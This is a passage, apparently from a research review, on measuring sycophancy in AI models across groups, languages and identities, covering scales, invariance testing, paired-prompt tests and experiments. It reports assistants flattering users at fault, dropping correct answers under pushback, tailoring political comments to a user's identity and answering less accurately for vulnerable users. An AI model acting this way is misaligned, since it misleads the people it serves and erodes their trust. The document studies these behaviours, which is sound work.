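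The third sample also confirmed the three facets. However, RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.11, above the usual limit of 0.10, until the researchers allowed for the similarity between the two reversed statements.

Facet scores are safer than the total score for comparing groups. Participants in the second sample who saw more obsequiousness in a bot trusted it less (a correlation of −0.26), while those who saw more excitement trusted it more (0.24). Two groups could give an assistant the same total score even if one saw mostly obsequiousness and the other mostly excitement.

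*The Social Sycophancy Scale* also tested AI models as raters on all 838 conversations, of which the human samples had read a selection. GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated the two kinds of bot even more sharply than people did, with *d* between 4.47 and 5.09. But their ratings also showed a gap of more than 3.5 in excitement, compared with about 0.5 in the human ratings. The models may have recognised a sycophantic bot and given it higher ratings on everything. A researcher who wants to know which facet a particular group perceives still needs raters from that group.

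Other measures use the transcript rather than participants' perceptions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counts the considerations a chatbot offers for and against the user's initial leaning. A reply with six points in favour and two against has a supporting share of 75%, and any share above half counts as sycophantic. The researchers also had a language model rate each transcript from 1 to 9 for flattery and, separately, for agreement. Participants' answering habits don't affect these scores, so the scores are suitable for checking that two groups in an experiment received equally sycophantic replies.

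Measures of how much an assistant affirms users depend on a standard for how much support is fair. Cheng and colleagues compared assistants' answers with highly rated Reddit replies and advice columnists' answers, and they acknowledge that these human answers probably reflect American norms. An assistant that affirms users more than American advisers do might not affirm them more than advisers in other countries would.

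### Noticing sycophancy and being moved by it

Sycophancy can affect people without their noticing it. After both tasks in *Invisible Saboteurs*, the researchers asked the 24 students whether they had noticed any difference between the chatbots. Seven described a difference related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness or a lack of alternative ideas. Five mentioned something else, such as formatting or tone, and 12 noticed nothing. Yet the students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in their program with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one.

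Some students blamed themselves, for example for asking the sycophantic chatbot uninformed questions. As a group, the students credited the less sycophantic chatbot with more alternative ideas but rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Neither regular use of AI nor knowledge of the subject predicted who noticed. The study had only 24 students, all from one university, so this is weak evidence that noticing is unrelated to either. Even the overall share who noticed, 29%, has a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 49%.

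In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants described the sycophantic assistant in words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the non-sycophantic one. The researchers also reported in *Science* that sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Recognizing sycophancy may protect people from it. Alternatively, because participants could judge the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, some may have called it objective because the reply had convinced them. The data can't separate these explanations because Cheng and colleagues did not assign perceptions of objectivity at random.

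For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Users reported detecting sycophancy by spotting stock praise at the start of replies, testing the assistant with ideas they knew were bad, comparing its answers with other sources, and noticing that it contradicted itself when they rephrased a question. The collection can't show what share of users notice sycophancy, because people who complain about it online have already noticed it.

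People who notice sycophancy don't always resist it either. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies on purpose. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* cites a 2010 marketing study by Chan and Sengupta in which flattery improved people's impressions even when it was plainly insincere.

Asking people in two countries whether their assistant flatters them doesn't reveal which country is more susceptible. If people in one country report more flattery, they may get more of it, expect less of it, or have a more familiar word for it. To find out whether noticing sycophancy protects people, researchers would have to vary how likely they are to notice it, for instance by warning a random half of each group that the assistant tends to agree with its users. They should also measure beliefs before asking about sycophancy, since the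 question could serve as a warning.

### Asking people how persuadable they are

Psychologists have developed questionnaires on susceptibility to persuasion, which would be far cheaper than an experiment in every group. *We Will Make You Like Our Research* (Modic, Anderson and Palomäki, 2018) presents one called StP-II, assembled from existing psychological scales. It has 54 questions in ten subscales, including self-control, attitude to risk, need for consistency and attitude to advertising. Most of the subscales measure traits that might make a person persuadable, so a high score is a prediction about how someone will respond, based largely on research into scams and consumer behaviour.

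In *Adaptive Persuasive Systems*, Kaptein and colleagues (2012) asked people how they respond to particular tactics, such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and then tested the answers against behaviour. Over two weeks, 73 people received text messages encouraging them to snack less. Those who got tactics to which they had reported being susceptible cut down more than those who got random or deliberately mismatched ones. This is evidence that people know something about which tactics work on them. It doesn't show that people who report high susceptibility are easier to persuade overall, or that these self-reports predict attitude change after a conversation with an AI.

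Testing whether a questionnaire about persuadability predicts attitude change would require giving people the questionnaire, randomly assigning them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, and estimating the interaction between score and conversation type. This would take as large a sample as estimating any other interaction. The scores would also have to predict attitude change within each country being compared. People who pride themselves on independence may deny being persuadable and still change their minds as readily as anyone else, so people in a country with lower average scores could be just as susceptible.

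### When equal changes produce unequal answers

The relation between an attitude and an answer can be written as

*x* = τ + λη + ε

where *x* is a person's answer, η (eta) is the attitude behind it and ε (epsilon) is random error. The intercept τ (tau) is the average answer of people whose attitude is at zero. It is higher in a group whose members tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them. The loading λ (lambda) is the number of points by which the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit.

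Measurement invariance means that equal scores stand for equal attitudes in every group, and researchers test for it at three levels:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong to the same facets in every group.
- Metric invariance means that each question also has the same λ in every group.
- Scalar invariance means that each question has the same τ as well.

To test this, researchers fit the model to all groups together, first with separate loadings and intercepts, then with equal loadings, then with equal intercepts too. If the fit gets clearly worse at a step, that level of invariance fails. The procedure needs several questions per attitude, so it can't be used on a single question, such as one asking people how right their behaviour was. It also needs many people. A test in 20 countries would take 6,000 participants at the Social Sycophancy Scale's target of 300 per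 sample.

Randomised experiments make part of the problem disappear. Within one group, the random errors average out and the measured treatment effect is

(τ + λη treated) − (τ + λη control) = λ × (η treated − η control)

If everyone in a country rates every statement a point higher than people elsewhere, the treated and control averages both rise by a point and the treatment effect stays the same. Because this difference in intercepts cancels, comparing treatment effects between countries requires only metric invariance, while comparing average attitudes requires scalar invariance.

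Unequal loadings bias comparisons of effects between groups. Suppose a sycophantic conversation shifts the underlying attitude by 0.5 in two groups, and the question has a loading of 1.0 in the first group and 0.7 in the second. The measured effects are 0.50 and 0.35, so a researcher would conclude that the second group is 30% less susceptible, although both groups are equally susceptible. A larger sample would only make this false difference more statistically significant. Unequal loadings can also hide a real difference. If the true effect in the second group were 0.71, both groups would have a measured effect of about 0.50.

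Dividing each effect by the standard deviation in its own group removes only part of the false gap. Suppose the attitude has a variance of 1 in both groups and the random error has a variance of 0.5. The standard deviations of the answers are then √1.5 = 1.22 and √0.99 = 0.99, and the standardised effects are 0.41 and 0.35. This shrinks the false gap from 30% to 14%. If the attitudes themselves vary more in one group than in the other, standardising introduces a new distortion.

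Even the intercept cancels only if the conversation doesn't change the answering habit itself and the scale leaves room for the whole increase. The first condition could fail if a flattering chat put people in such a good mood that they agreed more with every statement that followed.

### Response styles

A response style is a habit of answering in a particular way regardless of the question's content. A tendency to agree with most statements acts like a higher τ. A tendency to pick extreme options acts like a higher λ because it stretches answers away from the midpoint, so randomisation doesn't remove its effect.

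*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) found that students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in the United States and Canada, and that US students chose the extremes most often. The differences were small and did not change how the countries compared on average. By the equation above, if one group's answers lie 5% closer to the midpoint than another's, a true effect of 0.5 appears as 0.475, which hardly matters. Response styles become a serious concern when they differ by much more than 5%, or when the reported difference between groups is tiny.

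Reversed statements are the usual protection against habitual agreement, because agreeing with everything then raises some scores and lowers others. The Social Sycophancy Scale has two reversed statements, both measuring uncritical agreement. If people in one country rated every statement one point higher than their real opinion warranted, their scores for obsequiousness and excitement would each be 1 point too high, uncritical agreement a third of a point too low, and the total half a point too high. People there would seem to find the same chatbot both more servile and more critical than people elsewhere did. Comparing a sycophantic bot with a challenging one within that country would remove the error, as long as the ratings didn't reach the end of the scale.

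### Translation, vignettes and what has been tested

The standard check on a translated questionnaire is back-translation, in which a second translator puts it back into the original language so that researchers can compare the versions. Choudhary, Dastgeer and colleagues (2026) did this for a questionnaire in English and Arabic in *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*. Two bilingual researchers separately translated it into Arabic, a third reconciled their versions, and an independent translator turned the result back into English. The team then tested the questionnaire on a small group of bilingual students.

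Back-translation catches mistranslated words, but it is less likely to catch a difference in strength. For example, one translator might replace a mild English word for flattery with an insulting one, and a second might still translate it back as "flattery". Back-translation also can't show whether speakers of the two languages use a five-point scale the same way.

Choudhary and colleagues tested statistically whether their eight questions measure the same thing in Arabic and English. The questions cover how far students' everyday AI agrees with them, gives in and compliments their work. At ten Saudi universities, 389 students answered in Arabic and 153 in English. The same questions formed each scale in both languages, and scores calculated with the Arabic weights correlated at 0.998 or higher with scores calculated with the English weights.

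This result is reassuring about the combination of questions, but the test cannot detect either problem in the equation. If Arabic speakers rated everything a point higher, or if all their loadings were 30% lower, the correlation would stay the same. Because the students rated their own assistants, a score reflects how the assistant behaves, how much of that behavior the student notices, and any response style.

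No sycophancy questionnaire appears to have been shown to be invariant across countries. The Saudi study compares two languages in one country, and the article on the Social Sycophancy Scale reports no test of invariance between groups. The scale's participants all rated other people's conversations, and its developers caution that users may see less sycophancy when it is directed at them.

Anchoring vignettes can correct for differences in how people use a scale. Every participant rates their own case and the same set of short descriptions of fictional people. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King et al., 2004) used this method to compare how much say people in China and Mexico felt they had in government. China ranked higher on the raw answers, but the order reversed after adjustment for the vignettes.

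Participants in a sycophancy experiment could rate how right two fictional people were in a quarrel, one clearly at fault and the other barely at fault. Suppose group A rates them 2.0 and 6.0 on a 7-point scale, and group B rates them 2.6 and 5.4. The gap is 4.0 points for group A and 2.8 for group B, so group B's gap is 0.7 times group A's. Dividing group B's measured effect of 0.35 by 0.7 recovers the true effect of 0.50.

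The correction assumes that people judge themselves and the fictional characters by the same standard, and that both groups see the characters' conduct alike. The second assumption is doubtful for moral questions. If group B thinks reading a sister's diary is a minor matter, its ratings of the characters will be closer together because of its values, and the correction will overstate the effect in that group. Fixed chatbot transcripts could anchor ratings of sycophancy in the same way, but would carry the same risk where groups differ in what they consider ordinary politeness.

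### Actions and what they cost

Measuring actions avoids many of these difficulties. A signature on a petition has no midpoint, and a donation is measured in money. Measuring actions also goes further than asking about intentions, which people may never carry out. Attitudes can't stand in for actions either. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the people whose attitudes changed were mostly not the people who were persuaded to sign.

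An action means the same in two groups only if it is equally hard and risky for both. Signing a petition against a government policy carries almost no risk in one country but may endanger a person's job in another. Even if people in both countries change their minds equally, fewer will sign in the second. Subtracting the control group's signing rate doesn't fix this, because the risk keeps persuaded people from signing. Researchers can choose petitions on harmless local matters and ask participants in each country how risky signing would feel.

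Donation amounts are also hard to compare across groups, because the same sum is a bigger sacrifice where wages are lower. Letting participants donate from a bonus worth one hour of the local wage makes the sacrifice more comparable. The charity should also be about equally well known and trusted in each place, or the experiment will partly measure the charity's reputation.

Some outcomes, such as written messages and emails, fall between an answer and an action. In their hypothetical study, Cheng and colleagues had participants write a message to the other person in the conflict, and researchers could count how many of these messages contain an apology. In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people revised emails with an assistant's feedback. A language model then graded the emails against the rubric of an English test, without being told which version of the assistant each person had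 used. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, though users of the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average and users of the mildly sycophantic version about 7. A similar comparison in another language would need a rubric suited to that language's conventions, since an email that an English examiner would praise as direct may seem rude elsewhere.

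## Checking whether the assistant treats groups differently

An experiment on susceptibility has to give every group the same replies, so researchers first need to know whether the assistant replies to the groups differently. They can test this without recruiting participants by sending it messages that are identical except for what they reveal about the user. Any difference in the replies is a difference in what the groups are exposed to, not in how susceptible they are.

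### The paired-prompt test

The test starts with one question and two versions of the user. In one version the user says that schools should ban phones, in the other that they should not, and the rest of the message stays the same. The researcher sends each version many times, because the same prompt can produce different replies, and counts how often the assistant endorses a ban. The stance shift is the difference between the two percentages:

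stance shift = endorsement when the user holds the claim − endorsement when the user rejects it

An assistant that ignores the user's opinion has a shift of zero, whatever its own views are, and one that contradicts its users has a negative shift.

The researcher then repeats both versions with a different user identity, or in a different language:

| | User holds the claim | User rejects the claim | Stance shift |
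|---|---|---|---|
| Identity A | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Identity B | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

The group difference is 10 points. Comparing only the first column could mislead. If the figures for identity B were 60% and 20%, the assistant would endorse a ban less often for users with identity B, whatever their opinion, but it would follow both groups' opinions equally, with a shift of 40 points for each.

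A third version, in which the user gives no opinion, shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the assistant endorses a ban 50% of the time in that version for both identities. From that baseline, it moves 20 points towards A's users whether they favour or oppose a ban. It also moves 20 points towards B's users who oppose a ban, but only 10 towards those who favour one.

With 100 replies for each of the four percentages, the standard error of the group difference is about 9 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of 10 points. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power takes about 680 replies per percentage, or about 2,700 in all, which is cheap compared with recruiting people. The replies should come from many different questions, because 680 answers about phones in schools are little evidence of how the assistant handles tax or religion.

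A stance shift is not always sycophancy, since a user's opinion can be evidence. If someone says that her road floods every winter, the assistant has reason to think that it does. A stricter test is to give the assistant the same quarrel from each side. If it tells both people that they were in the right, at least one answer was too generous. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats siding with both people as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because it requires inconsistent moral judgements.

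According to the same article, two tests ranked the same models in opposite order. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement with users' factual claims, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which includes conflicts where Reddit users judged the writer to be at fault. A difference between groups in how much the assistant agrees with their factual claims may therefore disappear or reverse when users ask about their own conduct.

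### When the user states an identity

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a user's identity from that of the user's opinion. The researchers wrote 450 short news items, each with evidence for both a left-leaning and a right-leaning position, and asked 13 models to comment. The models received the item alone, the item with a description of the user, the item with the user's opinion, or all three. The descriptions covered nine types of American voter from a Pew Research Center typology, such as "Outsider Left" and "Committed Conservatives". Three AI models, including two of the 13, scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

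For each model, the researchers calculated the gap between its pull to the right and its pull to the left, which is a stance shift measured in points on this scale. Three of the models show how far the two effects can diverge:

| Model | Shift caused by identity | Shift caused by opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 4.0 | 8.3 |

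Kimi-K2.5 moved away from users' stated opinions but adapted strongly to their identities. A test using only stated opinions would have rated it as resistant to sycophancy. Across all 13 models, those that responded more to identity tended to respond less to opinion (rank correlation −0.76).

Identity could outweigh the opinion a user expressed. When a user described as a Committed Conservative argued for a left-leaning position, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B moved right by 6.9 and 6.8 points. Someone who disagrees with most of their group may therefore get comments suited to the rest of the group. The exact figures are uncertain because the three scoring models' scores agreed less when a prompt contained both an identity and an opinion.

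Fu and colleagues also checked how often the comments omitted one side's facts or arguments. The share was 9% with the news item alone, 20% with an identity and 28% with an opinion. They suggest that users are less likely to notice the effect of identity, because the replies look more balanced and users haven't stated a view to compare them with.

This study doesn't show that models follow some groups' opinions more readily than others', which is what the 10-point difference in the first table measures. The closest evidence comes from a further analysis of five models, which also varied a political persona assigned to the model. In that analysis, interactions between persona, identity and opinion explained at most 4.2% of the variation in stance. Identity seems mainly to have shifted the comments overall, so an imagined conservative got more conservative comments whatever he had said.

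The descriptions also stated the groups' politics, for example by calling one group Republican-aligned, so the models had little to infer. Age, gender or race alone might have much weaker effects. In a check of 100 replies, the AI scores correlated only moderately (0.63) with human ratings.

Some identities imply expertise as well as group membership. If an assistant defers more to a nurse than to a builder on a medical question, it may be responding to the nurse's training rather than their social group. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) describes a design that separates these two effects, in which users state the same wrong opinion with or without a claim to expertise.

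An assistant can also give some groups worse answers without agreeing with them more. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara put short user biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 tended to answer less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or limited English. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the result may not hold for current assistants. Researchers should still score accuracy separately from agreement, because an assistant that makes more mistakes for one group will mislead that group more often, even if it never flatters them.

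### Names, chat histories and memory

Real users rarely say how they vote or how educated they are. Researchers can instead sign the message with a name, but a name carries several signals at once. "Dorothy" and "Jayden" suggest different ages as well as different genders, and readers may also infer ethnicity or class. To isolate gender, researchers should use several names per group, match the groups on age, ethnicity, class and other characteristics, and ask people what each name suggests.

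Researchers can also use real chat histories. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at American colleges use a chatbot for two weeks, with an average of 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without each student's history, and had an AI judge check whether the replies pointed out any wrongdoing by the person asking.

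Giving the models a memory profile, a summary of what a user's chats reveal about them, increased sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT-4.1 Mini. The profile made no significant difference in Llama 4 Scout, but the full chat history increased its sycophancy by 25%. GPT-5.1, the newest OpenAI model tested, showed no significant change with either the profile or the full history, so memory doesn't necessarily make an assistant more sycophantic.

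Some of the increase had nothing to do with the individual user, since synthetic conversations also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more sycophantic and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar with invented users. Conversations that revealed a persona increased inappropriate agreement even when they belonged to a different persona, while long analytical texts slightly reduced it. To show that an assistant is adapting to a particular group, researchers therefore need to include a control condition with somebody else's history. Otherwise, they may mistake the effect of having any personal conversation in memory for the effect of the user's identity.

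Jain and colleagues also asked the students how well political explanations reflected their views. Explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and the shift was about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a 4-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the views of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. If a model infers some groups' views more accurately than others', it will tailor its explanations more to those groups. The study is too small to test this, since it had 38 students and only 11 called themselves conservative.

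Memory also makes another kind of sycophancy possible. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for assistants with memory, includes cases in which a user refers to something that is not in the assistant's records and the assistant confirms it anyway. An assistant might do this more for people who chat with it often, simply because they refer to past conversations more.

### When the user writes in another language

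A model may change its answer in one language because it is more susceptible to pressure in that language or because it lacked the knowledge to answer. Pokharel and Agrawal (2026), in *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, separated these causes by first asking each question without pressure. In each of six languages, they asked three models the same 200 questions, 100 from each of two collections, then objected to the answers in four ways without suggesting an alternative. The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

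| Model | English | Spanish | French | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26% | 19% | 24% | 16% | 20% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 46% | 47% | 53% | 48% | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 30% | 46% | 39% | 22% | 10% |

Qwen gave in most often in English, the language in which its knowledge was also greatest. The newer GPT-5.4 mini gave in much less and differed less between languages. The language with its highest rate also depended on the questions. It was English in the table, but Japanese on exam-style questions, at 30%, compared with 25% in English and 14% in Spanish. These figures don't support a general rule that English speakers get more or less sycophantic answers.

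Counting every changed answer would have suggested larger differences between languages than exist. In Pokharel and Agrawal's data, GPT-5.4 mini changed about 21% of its correct answers to the misconception questions but about 64% of its wrong ones. It would therefore change more answers in a language where it got more questions wrong, even if it defended correct answers equally well in every language. Changing a wrong answer after an objection may also be an improvement, but the researchers call it "uninformed deference" even when the second answer is right.

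*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available models in 38 languages. The researchers wrote one reply that endorsed the user's opinion and one that disagreed or refused, then calculated which reply each model gave a higher probability. All six models favored the endorsing reply more often in the five languages that standard training barely covers, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in widely used ones such as Spanish and Chinese. The gap ranged from 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M.

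For 14 languages in between, including Hindi and Tamil, the rate rose by 7 to 25 points in four of the models but hardly changed in Gemma 3 12B and Sarvam-M. Shah and colleagues attribute the small change in these two models to training data and vocabularies that cover some of these languages well. This suggests developers can remove much of the gap.

Some of the gap may reflect poor comprehension rather than a stronger tendency to agree. A model that couldn't read Khmer would choose between the two replies at random and score around 50%. Average rates are 35% to 57% in the least-covered languages, compared with 21% to 37% in the widely used ones. Poor comprehension may not explain the whole gap, since several models endorsed the user more than 70% of the time on topics such as illegal activities in languages like Khmer and Lao. But the way a model splits words in these languages into smaller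 units also affects the probabilities, and could push the rate above or below 50%. A paired-prompt test would help distinguish poor comprehension from a tendency to agree, because a model that chooses at random has a stance shift of zero.

In *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026) found large differences between major languages in how often models from 2024 agreed with a friend's opinion. They told each model that a friend held one of 353 opinions on climate change, abortion, feminism or atheism and asked for the model's stance. GPT-4o mini agreed with 45% of the opinions in Arabic and 18% in English. Gemini 1.5 Flash agreed with 43% in French and 2% in Portuguese.

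These rates aren't stance shifts, because no opinion is paired with its opposite. GPT-4o mini may have followed the stated opinion more readily in Arabic, but it may also have favoured different positions in Arabic or given fewer neutral answers. The collection contains opinions for and against each topic, so comparing agreement with the two sides would begin to separate these explanations. The opinions were also attributed to a friend, and a model might respond differently to the user's own.

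Translation can create a difference between languages by changing how forceful a prompt is. In Pokharel and Agrawal's experiment, GPT-5.4 mini abandoned 39% of its correct answers to the misconception questions after a blunt "That is incorrect" and a request to reconsider, but only 13% to 17% after the other three objections. A translator who softened the blunt version could make the model look steadier in that language. But speakers of that language may also object less bluntly, in which case the softer wording would be realistic. Researchers can have native speakers write objections of several strengths and compare languages at each strength.

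### Persuasive language for men and women

Assistants may also use different arguments on different groups. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for 150 persuasive messages, such as a request to a coworker to swap shifts. They also asked most of the models for 150 political arguments. They requested each text twice, once for a woman and once for a man. GPT-4o then compared the two versions on 19 features of persuasive style, in both orders to cancel any bias toward the text it saw first.

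All the models wrote differently for women and men. Texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional and to appeal more to relationships, while texts for men were more direct and relied more on logic and achievement. Human readers saw the same pattern in texts by Llama 3.3. The content could differ too. In arguing against a carbon tax, Llama 3.3 cited the cost of groceries for single mothers when writing for women and job losses in male-dominated industries when writing for men.

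The researchers tested GPT-5 mini in 16 languages and found differences in the same direction in all of them. The gap between texts for women and men was significantly larger in Chinese than in every other language except English. The size of the gap did not correlate with an index of gender inequality in the countries where each language is spoken, although matching languages to countries is only approximate. Because the researchers tested only one model, they cannot tell whether the larger gap in Chinese is typical of assistants or specific to GPT-5 mini.

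Pauli and colleagues kept every request in English and told the model which language to answer in. This avoids unequal translations, but people who want a Chinese message will often ask for it in Chinese. The study also varied the gender of the message's recipient, not the user's. To learn whether assistants try to persuade women and men differently, researchers would have to vary the user's gender and let the assistant argue with the user directly. The study also didn't test which style persuades better, so it isn't evidence that women or men are easier to influence.

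### Unequal scoring and artificial conditions

Most of these studies use an AI model as the judge, and the judge may be more accurate in some languages than in others. Pauli and colleagues checked this by translating all the replies into English and having GPT-4o score them again. The gender gap changed by 2% to 14% for most languages and by more for some, such as Vietnamese. Differences of about that size between languages could therefore come from the judge. The check is imperfect, because translation into English can lose real differences in politeness.

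Aldahlawi and colleagues had two people check 50 of the judge's decisions in English and 50 in Arabic, and found no errors. The error rate in each of these languages could still be up to about 6%, and nobody checked the other four languages. Errors at that rate couldn't explain the difference between 45% and 18%, but they could explain many smaller differences. Researchers should have native speakers score a sample in every language they compare, without telling them which opinion the user had stated.

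*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* notes that most tests also send their prompts through an API, which lets software connect directly to the model. This gives researchers more control, but people who use the same model in an app may get different replies, because the app can add its own instructions and stored memories. To learn what replies a group of users receives, researchers should repeat part of the test in the app, using accounts with realistic chat histories.

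## Testing who responds more to sycophantic replies

Several experiments, most of them in the United States, have randomly assigned participants to receive sycophantic replies. They aimed mainly to estimate average effects, and most tested group differences only as a secondary analysis. The clearest pattern is that people who like AI seem to give more weight to what an assistant tells them. This seems to apply to criticism as well, so it isn't quite the same as being more susceptible to sycophancy.

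### Affirmation and criticism in personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants read one of four dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts and imagined that they had written it. In one dilemma, a man tells his relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Reddit users had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writers. Participants then read a reply that either defended the writer or agreed with the Reddit verdict. The researchers prepared these replies in advance, so every group of users saw the same texts. In the third, people discussed their own conflicts in a live chat, and the replies varied with the conversation.

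The table shows how many points sycophancy added to or took from people's ratings on a 7-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared replies, in a warm or a machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Prepared replies, attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

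The effect also appeared in participants' messages to the other person in the dilemma. In an exploratory analysis, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

These effects are large partly because each one compares people who were affirmed with people who were criticised. In the live chat, the researchers told one assistant to treat the user's actions as justified and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable. They had no neutral version, and they note that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit affirmation. Ibrahim and colleagues did use a neutral comparison in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. They found that one sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

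The missing neutral condition matters even more when comparing groups. If sycophancy appears to affect one group more, its members may be easier to flatter, or they may be more affected by criticism.

The second experiment also showed that people can trust an adviser less without being much less influenced by it. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply rated the adviser 1.09 points lower on moral trust than those who believed a human had written it, but sycophancy changed both groups' judgement of the conflict by about the same amount.

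### Attitude to AI

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect of sycophantic replies varied with people's age, gender, race, familiarity with AI, use of AI, attitude to AI and five personality traits. Only the interaction with attitude to AI remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In the first experiment, the effect on people's sense of being right was about 0.3 points larger for each extra point on the attitude scale.

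The same interaction was not significant in the live chat (*p* = 0.08), and the researchers conclude that there is no reliable evidence for it when people discuss their own conflicts. That may be too cautious, because their results for willingness to repair are in the same direction. For each extra point of positive attitude, willingness fell by a further 0.21 points in the first experiment and 0.20 points in the live chat. Neither result survived correction within its own experiment, although the first came very close. But correcting each experiment separately ignores the agreement between them. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their precision, is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.055, which is 3.7 standard errors from zero. Even among the roughly 130 combinations of trait and outcome in these experiments, chance would produce a result that extreme only about 2% of the time.

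This calculation was post hoc and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment. The *Science* article mentions no such interaction in the second experiment, but half of the participants in that experiment thought they were reading a human's advice, so there was less reason to expect their attitude to AI to matter.

In the first experiment, people who liked AI seem to have given more weight to its verdict, whether it was flattering or critical. With both conditions pooled, attitude to AI had almost no relation to people's sense of being right, at 0.03 points per point of attitude. Since the slopes in the two conditions differed by about 0.31, they must have been roughly +0.18 after affirmation and −0.13 after criticism. People who liked AI therefore rated themselves as more right than others did after affirmation, and as less right after criticism.

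The results for perceived objectivity fit this explanation. In the second experiment, each extra point of perceived objectivity was associated with a 0.72-point larger effect on the sense of being right and a 0.52-point larger fall in willingness to repair. But the reply may have influenced these ratings, so researchers can't use them to identify susceptible people in advance.

### Age, gender and personality

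The other interactions that Cheng and colleagues list as significant before correction form no consistent pattern. In the first experiment, sycophancy raised moral trust in the assistant by 0.026 points less for each additional year of age, or about 0.8 points less for a 55-year-old than for a 25-year-old. No such result appears for the live chat. Among more agreeable people, sycophancy had a smaller effect on performance trust (confidence in the assistant's ability) in the first experiment and on the wish to return in the live chat. These are different outcomes, so neither result confirms the other.

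Average differences between age groups are no better evidence of susceptibility. Older participants in the first experiment were more willing than younger ones to repair the conflict, whichever reply they read, but in the live chat they were less willing. This reversal could reflect differences between imagined quarrels and the real ones that older and younger people remember.

Small studies of students aged 18 to 25 can't show whether young people are especially susceptible, even if the average effect is strong, because they include no older users for comparison. With a few dozen participants, the estimate of that effect is also imprecise.

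The claim that women rate flattery more favourably could mean that women give assistants higher ratings in general, or that flattery raises women's ratings more than it raises men's. The first experiment supports only the first interpretation. Men rated the assistant 0.3 to 0.4 points lower than women did for quality, trust and the wish to return, after controlling for whether it had affirmed or criticised them. A survey that showed only flattering replies would have found that women liked them more, even though women also rated critical replies higher. This general difference almost disappeared in the live chat.

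One result in the live chat supports the second meaning. Sycophancy raised the wish to return by 0.58 points less among men than among women (*p* = 0.03). This difference was far from significant after correction for the number of tests, and no similar difference appeared in the first experiment. It is weak evidence that women are more susceptible, but worth testing in a larger study.

The live chat results make it very unlikely that sycophancy increases the wish to return or the sense of being right in only one gender. But the researchers could not reliably detect a gender gap in the sense of being right if it was smaller than about 0.65 points, compared with an average effect of 1.03 points.

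The results are less informative for willingness to repair. If sycophancy reduced willingness twice as much in one gender as in the other, an experiment of this size would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. For age, the first experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.9 points in the wish to return between a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old, slightly more than the average effect. Comparisons by race are weaker still. The live chat, for example, had only 53 Asian participants.

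### Frequent users and everyday decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment in which the people who used AI most often seemed to fare better than others, although many people expect heavy users to be most at risk from sycophancy. The 1,510 participants, all American adults, each completed ten of 30 tasks, which included dividing $3 between themselves and a stranger, forecasting share prices, and rating a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation.

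Before deciding, participants indicated which way they were leaning, such as towards giving the stranger a lot or a little. For each task, chance then determined whether they had no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI, or a chat with an AI instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The researchers measured whether the chat drove people with opposite leanings further apart:

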